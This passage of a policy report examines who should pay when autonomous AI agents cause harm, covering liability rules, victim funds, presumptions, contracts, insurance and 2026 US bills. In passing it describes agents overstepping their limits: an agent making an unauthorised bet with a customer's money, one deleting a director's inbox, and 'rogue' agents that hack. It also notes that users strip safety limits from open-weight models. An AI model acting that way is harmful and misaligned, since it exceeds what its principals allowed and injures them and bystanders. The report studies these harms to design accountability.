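Research that Trout cites favours making developers liable, because operators can do less to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous or harder for outsiders to understand. But if only one party is liable, the others have less reason to prevent harm. In the earlier example, a cap on A's agent costs $2,000 and would save A an expected $1,200 a year and C $4,000. If only the developer were liable to C, A would have no reason to consider C's $4,000 and would leave the cap out.

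The developer could solve this by building in the cap or charging more for an agent without one. That should work for an agent the developer hosts and updates, but not for one that customers can alter freely. For those agents, it would be better to let C claim from the operator as well.

Open-weight models are the extreme case because anyone can download one, run it on their own hardware and change it. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says this makes supervision harder and lets users remove safety limits. It also reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that the models strengthen defences and transparency.

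Suppose B had run a modified open-weight model and then gone bankrupt. The original developer could say that somebody else had removed the model's limits, and that person might be anonymous or have no money. Strict liability would give C a claim but nobody who could pay it. Requiring operators to carry insurance, as most countries do for drivers, would partly solve this problem, because somebody has to run the model even if nobody knows who altered it.

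Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI systems to animals to show where this approach stops working. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, explains that they liken a risky system with an accountable owner to a pit bull and one without to a wolf. A pit bull's owner can pay for the harm it does, but no one is accountable for a wolf, so its victim needs another source of money.

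### A fund for victims

A compensation fund could pay C even if nobody discovered whose agents caused the backlog. C would have to prove its loss and that AI agents caused it. The money could come from a levy on developers and operators, from taxpayers, or both.

The weakness of a fund is that it spreads the cost so widely that nobody has much reason to be careful. If 10,000 operators shared C's $200,000 loss equally, each would pay $20. A would not buy a $2,000 cap to avoid a $20 charge. To counter this, the fund could charge more for riskier agents and sue careless firms after paying the victim. Those suits would again require proof of fault, but the fund would have to provide it instead of the pharmacy.

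Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, raises a different objection to using public money. Governments help compensate people injured by vaccines partly because vaccination benefits everyone. Making taxpayers cover the risks of private AI products is harder to justify when those products do not clearly provide a public good. A levy on the industry avoids this objection, but it makes careful firms pay for harm caused by careless or anonymous actors.

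Tran, drawing on work by Louis Pauly, sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly someone must respond. Private insurance works best when victims are easy to identify and losses are easy to measure. The restocking spiral fits that description once somebody has worked out what happened. A sudden market collapse like the 2010 flash crash is more complex and may require governments to act together, so an ordinary fund might not stop it or be large enough to cover the losses.

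An international fund could also let a victim in a country with weak courts and few insurers claim compensation without suing a foreign developer. But States would have to agree on who pays into it, and Tran doubts that they will cooperate easily while they are competing over AI.

### Presuming the cause

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have kept the fault requirement but made causation easier to prove. The Commission published the proposal in September 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement.

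Under the proposal, a claimant had to show that the defendant had broken a legal duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, and prove that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, had led to the damage. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system, the court would presume that it had. The defendant could then try to prove otherwise.

Suppose the law required a person's approval after three orders, as in the rule suggested earlier, and A ignored that requirement. C would have to prove the breach and show that the orders caused the backlog. The law would then presume that a person asked for approval would have stopped the agent, so C would not have to prove it. A could rebut the presumption with records showing that its staff always approved such orders, though those records might make A look careless in another way.

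For ordinary systems like A's, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. The proposal had stronger rules for AI systems that EU law classifies as high-risk. A court could have ordered a firm to disclose evidence about such a system and, if the firm refused, presumed that the firm had broken its duty.

A firm that could not prove its innocence might have to pay for harm it did not cause. The best argument for accepting this risk is that the firm controls the system and its records, and the victim controls neither. California's Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Summers v. Tice* when it required each of two hunters to prove that he had not fired the harmful shot.

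The proposal's larger weakness is that C would still need to show that a duty had been broken. A broke no specific rule in the actual spiral, so the presumption would not have applied. Tran describes a wider movement towards easing or shifting the burden of proof, which includes proposals to presume that an AI system is defective. A presumption of defect would help C more, because C would not first have to show that A had broken a rule.

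### Presuming that the delegating agent is to blame

Lawmakers could instead presume that when an agent delegates a task, its developer is liable for any harm done in carrying out that task. Jordi Weinstock, one of the Berkman Klein researchers, told Farrar that a single agent might split a task among thousands of others, so nobody could easily reconstruct the chain. Under the presumption, a victim would have to show only that the task caused the harm and which agent delegated it.

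In the earlier example, a clinic's agent asked a travel firm's agent for a "flexible" ticket, and the clinic lost $900 on one it could not cancel. The developer of the clinic's agent would have to pay unless it could show that the request was clear or that the mistake happened later in the chain. The developer is well placed to show this because it can make its agent keep a copy of every request.

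However, the travel firm's agent had also delegated, by asking an airline's agent for the ticket. A law would have to specify which handover counts. The first is usually the easiest for the victim to find, but choosing it could make a small developer liable for thousands of agents it did not choose. The developer could protect itself by letting its agent use only services whose providers had agreed to reimburse it. This might be reasonable for valuable jobs, but it could also keep small providers out of the market.

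The presumption would do nothing for C. A's agent placed orders and B's agent moved delivery dates, but neither gave the other a task.

### Agreements made before anything goes wrong

Firms that know they will deal with each other can settle many of these questions by contract. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes contract law as the least problematic area for AI because the parties can usually agree on a fair division of the risk, even if the system is unpredictable.

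*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a more automatic version, the Agentic Risk Standard. Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two other organisations published it in April 2026. For a simple job, such as preparing slides, a third party holds the customer's fee in escrow until someone has verified the work.

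Some jobs require the agent to handle the customer's money before anyone can check the result. Suppose a customer asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and the agent loses the money on an unauthorised bet. Under the standard, the agent's provider would have posted collateral in advance. An underwriter could also have promised, for a premium, to reimburse the customer. Payment would depend on whether the agent had done the agreed job, so nobody would have to prove carelessness.

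A and B could not have agreed to such a scheme with each other because neither knew the other's agent was involved. But their suppliers dealt with both and could have made every agent accept the same terms. For example, the terms might require each firm to deposit $50,000 and let an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision the firms agree to accept, divide any losses.

The terms could also make each firm bear its own loss. The partners in the International Space Station, for example, waive most claims against one another. Such an arrangement saves legal costs, but it gives A and B no more reason to protect each other than having no liability at all.

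A contract between A and B could not take away C's claim, since C never agreed to it. The contract could give C something extra, such as by making the deposits available to bystanders, but A and B would have little reason to offer that unless the suppliers or the law required it.

Existing contracts often give operators little protection. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), suppliers typically provide agents "as is", exclude lost profits and limit their total liability to the fees paid. Their promises to cover customers' legal costs rarely extend to harm that an agent does to outsiders. If A paid $6,000 a year for its agent and owed C $140,000, A would probably not recover even the $6,000 from the supplier. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, but buyers of standard products usually cannot.

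After an accident, the parties could also try mediation, in which a neutral person helps them reach a settlement. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* recommends this for disputes like the one between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Neutral experts could help both sides agree on what happened without publishing their secrets, and the firms could promise to change how they test agents. JAMS sells mediation services, but it concedes that mediation cannot replace public investigations or the rights of third parties. A private settlement also creates no precedent. The Cosmos 954 dispute likewise ended with a payment that left the meaning of "damage" undecided.

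The proposals differ most where ordinary negligence law fails. The table assumes that each proposal covers C's kind of loss and the agents involved.

| Rule | Would C recover if A and B were both careful? | If everyone liable were bankrupt? | If nobody could identify the agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No | Only from any insurance | No |
| Strict liability for developers | Yes | Only from any insurance | No |
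| Channelling with compulsory insurance | Yes | Yes, up to the limit | No |
| Compensation fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Presumption of causation | No | Only from any insurance | No |
| Contract between A and B | Only if it covers bystanders | Only from deposits or insurance | No |

A fund is the best option for C but the weakest at preventing accidents. Lawmakers could therefore use it only as a last resort, after strict liability and compulsory insurance. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from ARI, an American advocacy group, calls for more research on how combining approaches could protect the public while encouraging responsible innovation.

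### Can insurers price the risk?

Most of these proposals depend on someone being willing to sell insurance. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li says it is settled that owners are liable for their agents, but not yet settled how insurers should price the risk. Agents leave few records and may behave differently each time, so insurers cannot easily learn from past losses. Li mentions an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, where it was hard to establish afterward exactly what the agent had done and why.

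Interactions between agents also make it harder to tell which type of insurance covers a loss. Li imagines two agents that swap information while working on a shared task, and one reveals its owner's clients to the other. The loss might fall under insurance for cyber incidents, insurance for professional mistakes or both.

Tran reports that major insurers are piloting policies for financial losses from chatbots' false statements. Agents built on the same model are harder to insure because one flaw could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Requiring insurance before insurers can price such risks might keep useful agents off the market. Lawmakers could require a small amount of coverage at first and increase it as insurers gain experience.

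### Where American lawmakers stand

The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October the administration's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not specify what would happen to those that didn't.

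This policy relies on liability law that may not exist. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents on who must pay for harm by rogue agents or how careful developers must be. Weil told reporters that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still saw essential gaps in the law on 2 December, especially for model developers.

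Rejecting new rules also makes lawsuits harder to win, because courts often use rules to decide what a careful firm would have done. The safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September could serve as a substitute. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), they call for "layers of controls and audits". President Trump described them only as "morally binding", but a claimant could cite them as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable.

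The AI Agent Accountability Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, is one of two competing approaches in Congress to liability for agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as imposing civil and criminal liability for hacking. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, while a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

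Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

Hugging Face might be able to use either proposal, but only the Senate bill would require it to show that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. The Senate bill would not help C because nobody hacked the pharmacy. Trahan's draft is closer to what C needs, but it would help only if the final version covered purely financial loss.

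Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested a middle course at a Senate hearing on 30 September. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he recommended strict liability for developers and deployers if a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious injury, and floated a right for consumers to sue over agents' cyberattacks. His approach would protect people in the gravest cases and leave most business losses to negligence law. At the same hearing, several Republican senators emphasised competition with China, a version of the innovation objection that subsidies may not answer.

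Other drafts would set a general duty of care. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes a March draft that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes another that would combine a duty of care with federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws.

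Most American tort law comes from the states, so a federal law that overrides it could affect victims as much as one that creates new duties. A June House draft would preserve existing common-law claims, including product liability, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). If Congress removed those claims without replacing them, C could be worse off than it is now.

The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers before offering an AI system there, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Victims could then sue more easily, but they might still have to collect damages abroad. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's tort judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.
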